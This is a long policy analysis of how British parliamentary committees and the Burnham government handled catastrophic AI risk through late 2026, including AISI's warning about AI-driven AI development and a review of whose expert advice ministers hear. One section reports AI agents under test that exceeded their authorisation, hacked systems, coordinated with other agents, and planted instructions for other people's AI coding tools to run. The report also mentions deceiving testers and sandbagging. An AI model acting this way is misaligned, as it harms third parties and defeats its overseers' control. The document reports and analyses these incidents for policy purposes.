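| Commons science committee, May 2024 | How should Britain govern AI? | One challenge among twelve | Existing regulators, with new law if gaps appear |
| Human rights committee, September 2026 | Does existing law protect human rights? | Grounds for banning AI that could escape control | A wide AI bill and a single regulator |
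| Business committee, November 2026 | What rules would keep AI safe? | Dangers growing faster than the ability to manage them | Powers over developers, including a power to halt models |

The choice of witnesses explains less of the difference between the committees' conclusions than one might expect. The peers took evidence from Ian Hogarth, who had warned publicly in 2023 against a race to build "God-like" AI, but they still thought such fears exaggerated. The human rights committee heard one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field alongside a much more optimistic professor. All four committees also heard from the government or its testers. If witnesses determined conclusions, those of the peers and the human rights committee should have been closer.

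Advisers may matter more, because they help decide which arguments look respectable. A computer scientist advised the committee that played down existential risk, and a professor of law and ethics advised the one that wanted prohibitions. This is consistent with advisers mattering more, but two committees are far too few to establish it.

The question clearly affected what each committee proposed. An inquiry that covers only three years will find near-term dangers more pressing because it excludes slower ones. The human rights committee looked at people whom AI had already harmed and proposed a law covering everything from recruitment software to superintelligence. The business committee, which began by hearing from four frontier developers, proposed powers over frontier developers. These two reports came out nine weeks apart, so events can't explain much of the difference in scope.

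Timing is probably the best explanation for why the later committees were so much keener to legislate. In 2024 MPs could reasonably wait to see whether voluntary testing worked and whether regulators needed more powers. By autumn 2026 they had seen two more years of voluntary testing, and agents had escaped that summer. The science committee's change of tone supports this explanation. In May 2024 it thought existing regulators were the right ones to start with. On 4 September 2026 its new chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan about the agents that had hacked Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

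The summer's incidents were only part of the reason, though. The human rights committee had finished taking evidence before many of that year's most prominent developments, and its case for a bill rested largely on older harms. The date also influenced the question. If no AI agent had attacked anyone, the business committee would probably have kept studying jobs and growth, and it might have invited other witnesses. Nobody can cleanly separate the three explanations, because they affect one another and there are only four inquiries to compare.

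The committees disagreed about whether catastrophe was a distraction, but they all wanted stronger oversight of AI companies. The peers wanted compulsory tests, the science committee wanted ministers to expose companies that refused testing, the human rights committee complained that AISI had no statutory power, and the business committee wanted a legal right of access. A minister who can't decide how likely a disaster is could still strengthen oversight.

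### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that the government must decide which risks society accepts and which safeguards they require. It said the government should take advice from researchers and companies and answer to Parliament for the result. The committee was concerned about what happens under voluntary cooperation if AISI tests a model and considers its safeguards too weak, but the developer disagrees. The developer can still release the model, and would then be deciding how much danger everyone else must accept.

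The committee's first remedy is to define acceptable harms and set risk thresholds. Several of the other remedies depend on this one. For example, a regulator with the power to halt a model needs a lawful reason to do so.

Britain already does something similar for industrial hazards. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, generally treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as the most that a member of the public should bear. That figure would be a poor threshold for AI. Applied to all 69 million people in Britain, it would permit an average of 6,900 deaths a year. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of killing 100,000 people would pass, because each person's annual risk would be only about 1 in 690,000. A threshold for catastrophe would have to limit the chance of many people dying at once, as well as the risk to each individual.

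Even a well-written limit would be hard to apply, because someone must estimate whether a model exceeds it, and experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Ministers could instead base the threshold on abilities that testers can measure, such as giving novices substantial help with a pathogen, and require particular safeguards once a model reaches it. But they would still have to choose how much help counts as substantial, and that choice would involve an unstated judgement about deaths.

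Besides thresholds, the committee proposed combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is useful where nobody can write a precise limit in advance, because the developer has to look for dangers that Parliament didn't foresee. But courts usually decide what such a duty required only after something has gone wrong, which is tolerable for a faulty recruitment tool but not for an epidemic.

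One objection to giving ministers the decision is that they aren't neutral either. They want investment and growth, and Narayan is responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe. The committee's answer is accountability to Parliament, which is better than leaving the choice to a company that answers to its investors. But if ministers accept a risk because of secret tests on biological weapons, most MPs can't tell whether the decision was reasonable. The argument would be stronger if it let a few members see the classified evidence, as the Intelligence and Security Committee does for the intelligence agencies.

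### What the government accepted

The peers got part of what they wanted. In the same month as their report, ministers accepted in principle that frontier developers should face binding rules, but left testing voluntary, and no government had made it compulsory by December 2026. AISI has since done much of the work the peers requested on warning signs, by testing models for dangerous abilities. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in 2025, he included cyber attacks and child sexual abuse in its remit, which is close to the peers' priorities, though there is no evidence that he did so because of their report.

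The Commons science committee's recommendations passed to a Labour government that had promised to go further than the committee asked. The government accepted the principle of new legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024 but introduced no bill. AISI later reached access agreements with the major developers. These reduced the problem the MPs had complained about but did not give the institute any right to see a model.

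The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026, but none had appeared when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) went online on 1 December. Its ten signatories, including the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, told Burnham that the silence gave them little confidence in the government's commitment to dealing with the risks. The delay is awkward for ministers because the committee's central request is for a law Labour had already promised.

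The government answers committees' letters faster than their reports, though not necessarily more fully. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September and received a reply within a week. Narayan (2026) enclosed a newspaper article he had written and said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Byrne, senior officials admitted at the hearing three weeks later that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

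A formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027, but Burnham announced four principles for controlling AI at a hearing on 30 November. Byrne (2026) says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that they echo many of his own committee's. Burnham's principles included independent verification and rapid incident reporting, two of the ten gaps, but he offered them as the start of an international conversation and did not commit to a British law.

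## Autumn 2026: advice to the Prime Minister and what followed

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and that month his government set up a unit to pursue growth through AI. By the end of November he was warning MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that people had to stay in control of AI. This is the clearest British case of a Prime Minister changing position after hearing expert warnings about catastrophic AI risk. Most of the events have exact dates, so readers can check which advice came before which decision.

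### A taskforce for growth

The Cabinet Office announced the AI Taskforce on 24 July. Its job was to transform public services and raise growth across the country, and ministers wanted it to learn from the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce is a good model when everyone agrees on the goal and the difficulty is getting the state to move quickly, but a poor one for deciding whether companies should slow down.

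Lord Vallance, the chair, reports directly to Burnham. As Government Chief Scientific Adviser, he led the review that ministers cited in 2023 when they decided against early regulation. He became chair of the AI Taskforce and of a regional growth project on the same day. The unit answers to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now attends Cabinet, and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. Burnham, Vallance and Narayan each supplied a quotation for the launch. None of them mentioned a danger, though Narayan came closest by hoping that AI would help to "secure our country". The only sentence about AISI concerned its move to the same office.

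The announcement of the unit came four days before AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving their systems, and it is a fair record of what the new government wanted from AI at that point. It does not mention risk, but this proves little, because launch announcements rarely discuss risks.

### What the summer's incidents added

The traffic came from models that AISI was testing, which had begun to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. AISI also caught an agent planting instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to find and run them.

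After this incident and the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, ministers faced a problem that the law they had been putting off did not address. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would not have prevented either incident, because both happened during testing. AISI also warned that harm could come from capable agents exceeding their operators' authorisation in research settings, as well as from people misusing models on sale to the public. A law addressing this risk would have to govern how laboratories and the government's own testers contain unreleased models.

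AISI had seen only a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. The incident therefore shows that agents can misbehave, but it is very weak evidence about how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI also thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. An alert person stopped the agent, and a more capable agent might have fooled that person.

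### September: questions at home and a speech abroad

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, questioned voluntary commitments in a letter of 4 September, which UK Parliament published. In it she also asked Narayan what rules required anyone to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release. On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own.

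That same day, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to press for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July, almost two months earlier, but nobody confirmed the request until that week. AISI was investigating its own incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay. By then, the government's testers at AISI worked for the Prime Minister's office. The committee's MPs went on to write the most detailed proposals for controlling frontier AI.

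AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a much milder admission. Hubinger's figure, as reported, is the chance of a risk and not the chance of extinction, so officials could not enter it in the national risk assessment even if everyone accepted it. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

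Burnham raised the subject at the United Nations General Assembly later in September. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to get them agreed. A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

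Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory steps before its release. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) describes the pressure on Burnham to support it. A government that hopes to broker a deal with Washington has some reason not to sign a text Washington dislikes. Signing would also have committed Britain to calling for mandatory steps that it had not imposed at home.

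Very little had changed on the law. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September that existing regulators would regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This was the policy of the 2023 white paper, although the word "most" allowed for exceptions.

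### October: preparing for an incident

In a statement on 12 October, Narayan extended a programme in which officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own software. Two pilot schemes had already found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments and other bodies. He also announced that officials were working out how the government should respond if AI agents caused serious harm. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to handling.

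Both measures are easy to justify without settling how likely a catastrophe is. Software with fewer vulnerabilities is safer whoever attacks it, and preparing a response plan is a small burden compared with facing an emergency without one.

Narayan was more tentative about legislation. He was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to help operators of essential services understand and guard against the risk of losing control of AI. One idea was to identify and report near misses. The Bill sets security rules for services such as hospitals, energy and water, and for data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. It is not aimed at the companies that develop frontier models. If a hospital had to report that an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions, ministers would learn something about how AI fails in use,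 but they would still depend on developers to report what happened in their own laboratories.

He also promised to explore whether British hardware expertise could help with verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they build and run their systems. An inspector might, for instance, want a device in a data centre that records how much computing a training run has used. Verification matters because countries that distrust one another are unlikely to keep to an agreement on frontier AI unless each can check what the others are doing.

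Narayan advised the companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He added that the government would legislate wherever necessary. The advice had no backing in British law, and a company could follow it fully while using an unsafe system internally. Four days earlier, Breese had reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

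Ministers had recently met leading AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, at a gathering convened by the King. Narayan cited the event as part of the effort to keep AISI's access to new models. The King cannot make policy, but his invitations are hard to refuse, which helps a government that has no power to summon the people it needs to talk to. As with other private meetings, nobody had to publish minutes, declare interests or invite a critic.

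### AISI's letter of 29 November

On the last Sunday of November, Burnham received a letter from the two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, about AI companies' use of AI to build AI. AISI announced the letter the next day.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, explains how this works. Agents write and run code, fix the systems researchers rely on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This research can produce more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. If the process ever ran without human involvement, it would be recursive self-improvement.

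People need time to measure what a model can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. One worry is that this work may not speed up as much as AI development does. Another is that as AI does more of that development, each generation of models has more influence on the next, so a flaw nobody noticed in one model might shape its successor.

The growing length of the cyber tasks that models can complete shows how testers could fall behind. The doubling time that AISI had put at eight months fell to under five by February 2026, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. If the doubling time is *d* months and an evaluation takes *t* months, then by the time the testers finish, the newest models can handle tasks

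2^(*t*/*d*)

times as long as the model they tested. For a four-month evaluation, that is 1.4 times with a doubling time of eight months and 1.7 times with five. With a doubling time of two months it would be four times, and the testers would be describing something close to a museum piece. But this is a trend in cyber tasks, and a model that is good at breaking into networks may not be equally good at research.

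### How AISI worded its uncertainty

The letter expressed different levels of confidence in its claims. In the passages Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne published in a transcript, it stated as fact that companies were using AI to build their next models. It said there was evidence that this was accelerating development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could ever build better AI without people.

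Burnham then remarked that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed this to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says it after he has finished quoting. The quoted passage leaves open whether full automation is possible at all, whereas Burnham, giving his own interpretation of the advice, treated it as something that was getting closer. He may well have been right, as he had spoken to the heads of two of the leading laboratories two days before.

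AISI hedged its main conclusion several times. De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that if nothing changed AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control it. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, since many things could happen. They presumably meant something stronger, or they would have had no reason to tell the Prime Minister, but it is unclear how much stronger. One minister might read the sentence as a 20% chance and another as 70%, and British intelligence analysts have a published scale for avoiding this problem. AISI was also vague about the harm, writing of "potentially significant consequences", which could mean anything from a rise in fraud to the end of human control.

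Even so, AISI had gone further than GO-Science, which in 2023 had found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. AISI said what it believed would, or at least might, happen if nobody changed course.

AISI's comment on existing safeguards bears most directly on policy. The Straits Times reported that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is different from evidence that they will fail, but whether the difference matters depends on who has to prove what. The maker of a new medicine has to show that it is safe enough before anyone may sell it, so a lack of evidence keeps it off the market. Under the Conservatives' conditions of February 2024, by contrast, ministers would legislate only once they had concluded that safeguards were no longer adequate. AISI's finding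 would therefore give a Prime Minister who treated AI like a medicine sufficient reason to stop the release of much more capable models, while one who kept to the 2024 conditions could wait.

### The hearing of 30 November

Burnham made the letter public at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked how the government would deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham called his answer the start of "a new conversation about AI" and set out four principles:

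1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers aim for the greatest benefit and keep their models out of the hands of bad actors.

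Burnham suggested that the outside experts might work inside the laboratories, but the Prime Minister's Office left this out of its written version. Working there would be a large change because the experts could watch a model during training and internal use, which testers who receive it shortly before release cannot do.

Burnham told MPs that, under the fourth principle, developers should concentrate on getting models to good actors. Developers cannot do that with a model that anyone can download, so a government that took this principle seriously would have to restrict open release, but Burnham did not say that he would. None of the principles sets the risk threshold that the business committee had asked for.

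Burnham also told Byrne a little of what he was hearing from the companies, which No 10 had left out of its account of his calls to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He had been speaking to leading people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, and had picked up from some of them that "intervention is needed". He said even they were becoming worried that AI was accelerating without guardrails. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.

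Burnham's other evidence to the committee was about cyber attacks. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the rise could have been from one attack a month to seven, or from a hundred to seven hundred. Victims may also have become better at noticing when attackers used AI. As an example, he cited an attack that had forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline the week before. Its speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work.

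These attacks and the letter concern different dangers. Criminals who use AI to break into a ministry still control the AI, and the measures that keep them out would do little about a laboratory whose models design their own successors. Presenting the two together made the case for action more vivid, but it also made it harder to see which action to take. Burnham (2026) followed up in writing that evening in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

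### What the government decided

The Prime Minister's Office listed many measures on 30 November, and Narayan had announced others in October, but only some of them were decisions.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee, chaired by Burnham | Decided | All of them, along with AI's opportunities |
| £500 million in the Budget, on top of an earlier £200 million | Decided | Mostly cyber attack, with an unstated share for testing frontier AI |
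| Reviews of the attack on the pensions department and of every department's defences | Ordered | Cyber attack |
| Use of frontier AI to find flaws in government software | Under way and expanding | Cyber attack |
| Plans for incidents involving AI agents | In preparation | Loss of control |
| Amendment on whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services | Promised, but it commits ministers only to a review | Cyber attack |
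| Near-miss reporting and protection against loss of control under the same Bill | Under consideration since October | Cyber attack and loss of control |
| International standards drafted by AISI | Promised before the G20 meeting in Miami | Loss of control and misuse |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | An aim for the G20 presidency in 2027 | Loss of control and misuse |

AISI warned in its letter that people might lose the ability to oversee AI, yet nearly all the firm decisions the government had made were about cyber attacks. This was defensible, because ministers can fix the government's own computers without anyone's permission, whereas the systems AISI was worried about belong mostly to American companies. But Burnham could have justified almost all of the cyber measures by citing the attack on the pensions department, even if AISI had never written to him.

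The Cabinet committee may be the most important item. Its remit covers both AI's opportunities and its safety. Cabinet committees settle disputes between ministers, and their decisions bind the whole government, so a minister responsible for growth and one responsible for security would have to argue their cases in front of the Prime Minister. However, Cabinet papers normally stay secret for many years, and the public may never learn how the committee judged an expert's warning.

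The £500 million is hard to assess because No 10 did not divide it between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, so a tenth of the money would make a great difference to its testing, but AISI may get much less.

### An agreement abroad before a law at home

Burnham did not announce the AI bill his party had promised. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law.

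The case for agreeing internationally first is that an agreement could reach the companies that matter. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Burnham had argued at the UN that Britain was unusually well placed to talk to both, and to the EU. Britain also chairs an international network of testing bodies whose members include the United States and the EU, so officials would not have to start the technical work from scratch. If Parliament passed a law first, it might have to rewrite it a year later to match whatever the G20 agreed.

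The first objection to relying on the G20 is timing. Burnham will not host its leaders until November 2027, and he acknowledged at the hearing that the world could not wait that long. The G20 also works by consensus, so one reluctant government can hold up the whole text, and President Trump had rejected curbs on superintelligence in September. Burnham used Trump's word "guardrails" at the hearing, perhaps to make agreement easier, but governments are most likely to agree on wording that commits them to the least.

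Britain would also be asking other countries for things it does not require itself. Two of Burnham's principles are that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check their work. No British law obliges a frontier developer to do either. A short Act imposing those two duties would be unlikely to conflict with any compact worth signing, because a compact without them would omit half of what Burnham proposed. Ministers could leave harder questions, such as when to halt a model, until other governments had agreed on an answer. Passing the simple parts first would give Britain a law to show the other members. The government has not explained publicly why it should wait for those members before legislating.

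### What changed Burnham's position

Burnham told Byrne that his intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders. The dates support some parts of this account better than others.

The letter cannot have started the shift, because Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in September, and the Budget had allocated the new money before the hearing. The government is also unlikely to have devised four principles, a programme of standards and a named compact between Sunday and Monday, though it could have created a committee that quickly. AISI also had its primer ready for the same day. This suggests that the announcement was already planned and that the letter supplied the published reasons for it. AISI probably had more influence before the letter than through it, because its directors work in Burnham's office and could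 have been briefing him for months.

The incidents fit the first part of the change much better. In late July the government talked about AI almost entirely as a source of growth. Six weeks later Narayan told the Commons about agents that had acted on their own, and by October officials were planning for emergencies. AISI's discovery and the attack on Hugging Face are the obvious events in between. They do not explain the emphasis on recursive self-improvement in November, since none of the agents had been building a better model. That emphasis seems to have come from AISI and the companies.

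Burnham gave particular weight to the companies' alarm, saying that "even they" were worried. A developer that asks for intervention appears to be speaking against its own interest, which naturally makes people trust it more. But Byrne pointed out at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it used AI to keep AI safe. A Prime Minister still needs to see the evidence behind a company's warning.

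AISI and the companies are also less independent of each other than Burnham's list suggests. Most of what is known about AI building AI comes from a few laboratories, and part of AISI's primer covers the evidence that governments and the public would need to track it. When AISI told Burnham that AI was speeding up development, it was probably relying heavily on what developers had told or shown it. The foreign leaders he spoke to may have heard from the same developers. If he took the agreement between AISI, the companies and these leaders as several separate confirmations, he was more confident than the evidence allowed.

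## Which expert communities are asked, and what interests they have

The advice Burnham received in November 2026 came largely from AI developers, or from testers who rely on them for access. Many other people have useful but partial knowledge of catastrophic AI risk, and nearly all of them stand to gain or lose from the government's decisions.

### What each group can see

Company researchers see new models before anyone else. In its 2023 paper on future risks, the UK government accepted that developers might know more than outsiders about when the next models would arrive and what they could do, though even developers could not fully explain how their models worked. It also said that companies attract investment by seeming to have powerful models, and that this was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. A researcher's warning can therefore be sincere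 and still suit the employer. Company researchers also have no special knowledge of how a hospital copes without power.

University researchers in machine learning can explain why a method works or fails, and can contradict a company without losing their jobs. But they seldom have the computing power to train a frontier model, or permission to examine an unreleased one. In 2023 developers usually ran the most extensive tests themselves, with little outside review.

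AI safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research study how a model might deceive its testers or escape their control. Few other people have thought about loss of control for as long. These groups also attract staff and donors who are already convinced of the danger, and an organisation founded to reduce a risk would find it hard to announce that the risk was small.

Specialists in biological and chemical weapons know which practical steps most would-be attackers fail at, which a model's test score doesn't show. But they can be poor judges of AI progress, as most of the biosecurity experts in Williams and colleagues' study were.

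Cyber and intelligence staff see real attacks and learn what hostile groups are planning. This gives them excellent evidence about misuse by people, but little about what an AI system might do unprompted. They can't publish most of this evidence, so ministers ask everyone else to trust a summary.

Scholars of extreme risk compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which helps a government that can't prepare for everything at once. Forecasters can turn a vague worry into a probability. Neither group has a record of predicting global catastrophes, because there have been so few.

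Specialists in law, labour and social harm know how institutions hurt people, who gets blamed and whether anyone will enforce a rule. They can tell ministers whether a safeguard would fail in court, but usually not whether a model could evade shutdown. They also have interests of their own, since a trade union exists to protect its members and a digital rights group needs supporters for its campaigns.

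### A count from three lists

Three published lists give a rough idea of whom the state consults: the acknowledgements in GO-Science's 2023 paper, the first advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the witnesses at the business committee's hearing of 13 October 2026. In the table, each person counts once per list, under the post or organisation given beside their name. Anyone with more than one post or organisation is in the first row that fits, so a professor who also works for an AI company counts as company staff. The four researchers at the hearing are all in the safety row, although the committee listed no organisation for one of them.

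| Affiliation | GO-Science, 2023 | Advisory board, 2023 | Business committee hearing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| AI safety or extreme-risk organisation | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Government or public body | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| University, research institute or hospital | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 7 | 11 |

Seven of the 15 company experts GO-Science named worked for Google DeepMind, more than from any other organisation. If each person were counted under the first post in their entry, two of the 15 would move from companies to universities.

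Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, is on both 2023 lists, so the table covers 67 people. None is listed with a post in biosecurity, virology or chemical weapons, although engineered pathogens are among the dangers ministers mention most. None represents a trade union or a human rights group.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is not in the table, heard from a wider mix. It mentions hearing from campaigners, legal experts, science communicators, entrepreneurs and regulators, as well as academics and large technology firms.

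These lists leave out a great deal. GO-Science also thanked unnamed officials from 18 departments and other public bodies, including GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, and some of them may well have been weapons specialists. The lists don't show how much each person contributed, and nobody publishes the names of people who declined. Affiliations also omit earlier jobs and sources of money. Paul Christiano counts here as a safety researcher, though he had worked at OpenAI, and Matt Clifford counts as a public official, though he had co-founded a venture capital firm. In 2023 critics of the government's choices complained about who was left out and who had paid the people included.

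### The open letter before Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States among the signatories.

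They objected that the guest list gave a few corporations the chance to shape rules for their own products and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also wrote that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs through an algorithm's decision or being treated unfairly by lenders because of their postcode.

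In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill acknowledged the criticism of the summit's narrow guest list but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead on the subject at all.

The letter's case is strong on questions of how much risk to accept and who should bear it, which the head of a laboratory has no better claim to answer than a warehouse worker. It is weaker on technical questions, because a union official can't usually say whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The signatories asked for an "equal seat at the table" without distinguishing between these two kinds of question.

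They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This is partly right, because clear liability for developers and compulsory incident reports would help with both a biased recruitment tool and an AI agent that has escaped human control. But work on recruitment tools won't teach anyone how to detect a model that is deliberately failing its tests.

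Clifford, who had represented Sunak at the summit, thought safety included present harms. Six days after the summit ended, he told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias, misinformation and electoral interference to be safety risks, according to the House of Commons transcript. That is a sensible definition, but it did not add anyone who studied bias to the guest list.

### Advisers with effective altruist funding

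Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. Some of its richest donors decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best ways to do this, and they paid for much of the early research. In 2023 journalists began to ask how much influence these donors had over British policy.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported findings by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. Christiano was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping the Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The Citizens also found that Google had committed a total of $10 million since 2016 to Mila,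 Yoshua Bengio's institute, and that Demis Hassabis had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First. The department did not respond when the reporters asked what its conflicts policy meant in practice.

The Citizens identified connections, but no case of anyone changing their advice to please a donor. Google's money does not seem to have made Bengio complacent about AI. The critics also had a subtler theory, that talk of doom benefits the largest companies because it distracts from the harm they already do and justifies rules that keep out smaller rivals. This is hard to test, because a company that played down the danger would also look self-interested.

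One reply to the complaint about donors is that hardly anyone else had studied these risks. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that around 300 people were working directly on reducing the chances of such a catastrophe, and that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. These figures come from the effective altruism movement itself, but the field would still have been tiny if the true number of people was 1,000.

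In a field that small, links to the main donors are almost unavoidable. If four in five of the 300 had taken money from those donors, a minister who picked five at random would have a more than 99.9% chance of getting at least one funded adviser, since the chance of getting none is about 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. The links are therefore poor evidence of favouritism but better evidence that the advisers shared assumptions, which is a problem even if they are all honest.

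The reply also depends on what counts as studying the subject. Most people who had spent their careers on pathogens, nuclear safety or computer security weren't among the 300, though they knew a great deal about how disasters happen. A government that recruits only from people who already work on AI catastrophe will rarely hear from anyone who considered the arguments and decided to work on something else. The Frontier AI Taskforce did look further in some cases. One of its first partners was Trail of Bits, a computer security firm. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking safety-critical systems, led the firm's part of the work.

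### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

People often call the two sides of this argument "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that the perceived conflict between them affects how much people working on AI trust one another and collaborate. They accept that the approaches differ in important ways, but warn against dividing the field into "us" and "them", and cite climate change and Covid-19 as policy debates that became politicised.

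Distrust of the other side's funding makes an existing disagreement harder to settle, because it gives people another reason not to change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, weeks of discussion hardly changed the views of either the worried experts or the sceptics.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The campaign group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Whether "outsized" is fair depends on the comparison. The $50 million spent in 2020 was very little beside the billions spent on making AI more capable, but it would be a large sum for most campaign groups.

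Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The same may not hold for government priorities, because departments have fixed budgets and ministers have limited time.

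British spending gives the critics some support. Ministers initially gave the Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million, ten times what they later offered regulators. However, they originally wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, so its safety work may have displaced a national language model rather than research on discrimination. Peter Kyle's decision in 2025 that AISI would not work on bias is clearer evidence of a choice between safety work and work on discrimination, though he left bias to other officials.

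In October 2026, Breese described legislators as still caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. One present harm Breese mentions is a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to warfare. Experts on bias and on extreme risk would both have had reason to study that report, which suggests that the division between present harm and future catastrophe reflects experts' careers more than differences between the dangers.

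### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth was a technology investor before he became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, and he owned shares in companies whose products it might examine. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. When ministers announced his appointment, they said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models, according to the department's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

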